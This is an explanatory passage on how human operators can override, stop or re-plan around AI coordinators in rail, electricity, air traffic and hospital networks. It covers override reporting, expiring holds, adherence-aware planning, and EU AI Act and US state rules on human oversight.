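The only controller on duty was handling two workstations, and maintenance had degraded his conflict-warning system. He noticed the danger late and told the airliner to descend. Seconds later, the airliner's onboard system issued an instruction to climb, while the cargo jet's issued one to descend. The cargo crew followed their system, but the airliner's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

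Either source of instructions could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. German investigators found that the rules on which one to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, clarified that pilots must follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller says otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. They must tell the controller as soon as they can, and return to their cleared route once the conflict is over.

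This rule shows that a network needs to settle beforehand which instruction to follow when two conflict. It is not a precedent for trusting people over computers, because it puts local equipment above a central person. It also shows when local re-planning can be safe. The collision-avoidance system chooses a new path for each aircraft, but only up or down, for about a minute, and after coordinating with the other aircraft. A dispatcher who improvises a route usually hasn't coordinated it with the next dispatcher.

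### Reporting the reason

After stopping a train, the dispatcher can report the reason and let the coordinator plan again. The report should describe the constraint, not just the train. If a crew is on the track and the dispatcher blocks only train A, the coordinator may send train C down the same track three minutes later. An entry such as "track 2 closed until 10:30" keeps every train off it.

A report takes time to enter, and some facts fit no field on the form. The shift leader in Bradford who thought a patient did not look well had no number to type in. A language model could turn a spoken message into a constraint, but it would need to read the result back for confirmation, because a wrong track number would close the wrong line and leave the crew exposed. Staff can also exaggerate, as they may when wards compete for a nurse, so somebody has to check a sample of reports.

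### Overrides that expire

An override can stay in place after the reason for it has ended. Suppose dispatchers hold freight trains for problems that last 12 minutes, but one time in five they forget to release the train until the end of the shift, four hours after the hold began. The average hold then wastes about 46 minutes. If holds expire after 15 minutes unless a dispatcher renews them, the average waste falls to 0.6 minutes.

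If overrides expire on a timer, dispatchers face a stream of renewal prompts, which they may learn to click through. The greater danger is that an override expires while it is still needed. If it protects a crew on the track, its expiry could kill someone. A timer therefore suits choices about order and priority, where the coordinator can safely resume control. A stop that protects a person should last until someone who has checked the site releases it, as with the crew leader's tag on the power line.

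### A preview of the network cost

The coordinator can simulate an override and show the result before the dispatcher confirms it. In the single-track example, the screen would show that sending the freight train first adds 16 train-minutes of delay, mainly because the passenger train misses its slot at the junction.

But the preview uses the coordinator's data. If that data doesn't include the passenger train's delay, the screen will still show a loss, and a dispatcher who trusts it will drop a good override. The screen should therefore show the assumption behind the number, here that the passenger train arrives at minute 2, and let the dispatcher correct it. The GridOptions tool for grid engineers partly does this. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, it gives evidence for and against each of several options instead of a single recommendation, to prevent both too much and too little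 reliance on the software.

A preview also takes time to compute and read. It makes sense for a route change twenty minutes ahead, but staff should not have to read one before an emergency stop.

### Limits and escalation

Staff can have full freedom within limits that protect the rest of the network, such as the agreed order and times at the borders between Dutch dispatching areas. A dispatcher might be allowed to reorder trains as long as each reaches the border within two minutes of its planned time.

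Whether small delays can add up across areas depends on how the railway words the limit. If each area may add two minutes to a train's journey, a train that crosses five areas can arrive ten minutes late without anyone breaking the rule. If the limit applies to the planned time at each border, delays can't build up in this way, but the coordinator has to leave room for a train to be two minutes late at every border, which reduces the number of trains it can run. The limits also stop helping in a major disruption, when no local choice can meet them.

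The dispatcher can then escalate to a regional controller, who sees several areas and can change the limits, but this takes time. If the engineer in the earlier grid example has eight minutes to decide and needs three to understand the problem and two to explain it, the regional controller has three left. Escalation also fails when many people need it at once, as Waymo's remote staff found in the San Francisco power cut.

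Someone must also decide whether the plan proceeds or pauses while the dispatcher waits for an answer. If it proceeds, a slow reply has the same effect as a refusal, but if it pauses, every referral causes a stop. Pausing is reasonable where stopping is safe and causes little disruption, which is true of most trains but few aircraft.

### Review without penalty

A railway can make staff less afraid to override by reviewing decisions to learn from them and keeping the results out of appraisals. Reviewers should judge a decision by what the dispatcher knew at the time. In the single-track example, a dispatcher who acted on a phone call that was 80% reliable made a good decision, even if the call turned out to be false.

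The reviewers should also examine instructions that dispatchers accepted. If they look only at overrides, accepting the plan remains safer for a dispatcher's reputation, and nobody learns how many bad instructions dispatchers accepted.

Aviation's long experience shows that an industry can separate learning from punishment. The FAA generally waives fines and licence suspensions for unintentional violations that pilots or controllers report within ten days to a system run by NASA, though not for crimes or accidents. EU law similarly protects aviation staff who report incidents, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful violation. But these schemes rely on voluntary reports, whereas a coordinator logs every override automatically. A railway would therefore have to promise not to punish dispatchers using records it already holds, and dispatchers might not believe the promise.

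Reviewing 40 decisions a day at 15 minutes each would take ten hours of staff time, so most networks would have to review only a sample. Software could do some of the work. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe "mirroring", in which an AI shows operators patterns in their own decisions. It might show a dispatcher that he or she tends to favour freight trains late in a shift, a pattern reviewers would miss if they looked at single cases.

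### Planning for people who deviate

A coordinator can also allow for overrides when it makes the plan. Most planning software looks for the instructions that would work best if everyone followed them. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) look for the instructions that work best given that people will follow only some of them, an approach they call adherence-aware optimisation.

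Let θ be the chance that staff follow an instruction. When they don't, they do what they would have done without the software. What happens in practice is then a mixture:

actual practice = θ × recommendation + (1 − θ) × usual practice.

Suppose dispatchers usually hold a late freight train in the yard until the line is quiet, which causes 20 train-minutes of delay. The coordinator can recommend one of two plans. The ambitious plan sends the train out at once and then moves it into a siding so that an express can pass. This plan causes 10 train-minutes of delay if the dispatchers follow both instructions, but 60 if they send the train out and then leave it on the main line out of habit. The cautious plan has one instruction, to send the train out just after the express, and causes 15 train-minutes of delay.

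The average delay under the ambitious plan is

(1 − θ) × 20 + θ × [θ × 10 + (1 − θ) × 60].

Under the cautious plan it is (1 − θ) × 20 + θ × 15.

| Chance that staff follow each instruction | Ambitious plan | Cautious plan | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0 | 15.0 | 20 |
| 90% | 15.5 | 15.5 | 20 |
| 80% | 20.0 | 16.0 | 20 |
| 70% | 23.5 | 16.5 | 20 |

The ambitious plan is best only if staff follow more than 90% of instructions. At 70%, the share of recommendations that staff followed in the German rail pilot, it does worse than giving no advice. The damage comes from dispatchers carrying out only part of a plan whose steps are linked.

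In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example, advice that would be the best possible under full compliance does worse than usual practice whenever compliance is below 95%. They also prove that, for any level of compliance strictly between 0 and 100%, there are problems in which such advice does worse than no advice by an arbitrarily large margin. This is a worst case, and partial compliance may do far less harm in real networks.

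Partial compliance can also help. In a variant of the researchers' example, the software gives good advice at the first step and poor advice at the second, where usual practice is better. Usual practice alone scores 0.50 and the software alone 0.55, but staff who follow each instruction half the time score 0.775 on average. Partial compliance can't outperform the software's plan if that plan is already the best by the researchers' measure.

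Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show how to convert the adjusted problem into a standard planning problem, so it is not much harder to solve than the ordinary one. A rough estimate of θ is often enough, because the best recommendation stays the same over a range of compliance levels and then switches, as it does at 90% in the table. The same recommendation remains the best safeguard even if staff deviate at the worst possible moments, as long as their chance of following an instruction never falls below θ.

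The model's main weakness is that it does not account for why people deviate. It treats a dispatcher who refuses an instruction because a crew is on the track the same as one who refuses from habit. A coordinator that treats both refusals as noise will plan around them and may never receive the information about the crew. It could also plan too cautiously, because it would expect refusals even under a sound, ambitious plan, which a dispatcher who overrides only faulty instructions would follow in full. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's extensions let θ vary with the situation and the action, which helps if the railway has enough records to estimate it. Adherence-aware planning therefore also needs staff to report why they override instructions.

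### Who does what in air traffic control

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers and describe what each would do in air traffic control. People in the real-time layer watch individual outputs and intervene before harm occurs. Those in the systemic layer look for patterns over weeks and change the software. Those in the compliance layer check that the organisation follows the rules.

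Frontline controllers and their supervisors make up the real-time layer. They may immediately override or ignore the AI's recommendations in their own sector. They can also modify a recommendation, check it with a pilot or a colleague, temporarily switch off a particular AI function, or refer the problem to technical staff. They therefore have a power to stop and some power to re-plan, but only within their sector.

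The systemic layer depends on logs that nobody can alter and on tools for replaying incidents. The logs would record each prediction and the steps behind it, such as the wind estimate, so an expert could see whether a controller rejected a route because that estimate was wrong. If controllers in several sectors report the same fault, developers can correct it once for everyone, though in most organisations a change must first run in simulation for several weeks without an incident.

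The framework also lists ways this can fail. A solution to one conflict may create another, controllers may be too busy to check, and it may be unclear whether the controller or the supervisor is responsible. Gaube and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied their template to hiring, where each of two official overseers could leave an issue to the other. Their air traffic example is a design on paper, and they did not measure whether it prevents accidents.

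### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to intervene or bring the system to a halt "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

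These powers cover both stops and local re-planning. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" leave room to grant more of one than the other. Article 14 doesn't address how an override affects the rest of a network, and it doesn't require a preview, a time limit or a review.

The requirement is not yet in force because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A privately run network that installs a planner in 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting Article 14.

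The Act's coverage of the four sectors is patchy.

| Sector | Is software that plans the network high-risk? | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Only if it is a "safety component" | If so, from December 2027 |
| Rail | Not on the list, but possibly through rail safety law | Not directly |
| Trading | No | No |
| Hospitals | Emergency triage is, but ordinary bed and theatre planning generally isn't | To triage, from December 2027, and to some medical devices, from August 2028 |

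The Act's high-risk list includes road traffic but not railways. EU law on railway equipment can still make an AI system high-risk, but the Act leaves the detailed requirements for such products to the sector's own rules, which are to include equivalents of Article 14 later. The same applies to civil aviation. EU financial rules separately require trading firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, whether or not they use AI.

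For electricity, the main question is what counts as a safety component. The 2026 amendment excludes AI used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as efficiency and performance optimisation, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An AI planner that normally saves money might black out a hospital if it failed, so it could be classified either way.

Examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* don't fully settle this. AI that detects anomalies is high-risk if it supports decisions about power loads, grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. A system that forecasts imbalances 15 minutes ahead is also not high-risk, even though the Commission accepts that its errors could affect grid stability. In road traffic, AI is high-risk if it adjusts the traffic lights, but not if it only provides analysis.

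The Commission thus tends to treat software that acts on its own as riskier than software that only advises. This makes sense if people check the advice. But when a tired engineer accepts every recommendation, an advisory system has nearly as much control as an automatic one, and it may still not be covered by Article 14.

The examples come from draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, before the amendment became law. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). Under the draft, the infrastructure rules would apply only to organisations that governments have designated as critical, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026).

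Another part of the EU AI Act's high-risk list may affect control rooms more. It covers AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, or to allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. An AI system that rates dispatchers by how often they override the plan would therefore need human oversight, even if the planning system did not. Software that assigns nurses to wards purely by patient numbers would probably not be covered.

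### State law in the United States

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which became law in 2025, mainly limits the government's power to restrict people's use of computers. It also requires anyone who deploys an AI system that controls critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised standard, such as the framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An earlier draft would have required the ability to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. Ohio legislators introduced a similar bill in 2025.

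A California bill from the same year, SB 833, went further. It called for a person to monitor AI systems that control critical infrastructure for state agencies, and to approve their actions before they take effect. In effect, this would make advisory mode a legal requirement. Prior approval would work for a plan made hours ahead, but much less well for a control room that issues five instructions a minute.

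### Whom the rules protect

Article 14 protects someone's ability to intervene, but the organisation chooses who that is. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A grid company could choose the engineer at the desk or a small team at headquarters. If it chose the team, the engineer who hears from a repair crew might have no right to override the system. Article 14 also doesn't bar employers from punishing an overseer for a wrong override.

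Montana's law does not itself require an overseer and leaves that decision to the risk management policy. California's bill required a human monitor but did not reserve the job for frontline staff. The Right to Override Act, the US Senate bill on AI in patient care, is unusual in protecting clinicians who override the AI.

Older safety rules are more specific. US power-line rules specify which crew leader must give a release before the control room can proceed, and aviation rules specify which instruction pilots must follow. North American grid standards give the transmission system operator the power to shed load. Each rule covers a narrow action with foreseeable effects. An equally specific right to override any instruction from a network-wide planner would be much harder to write, because using it may harm people whom the operator cannot see.
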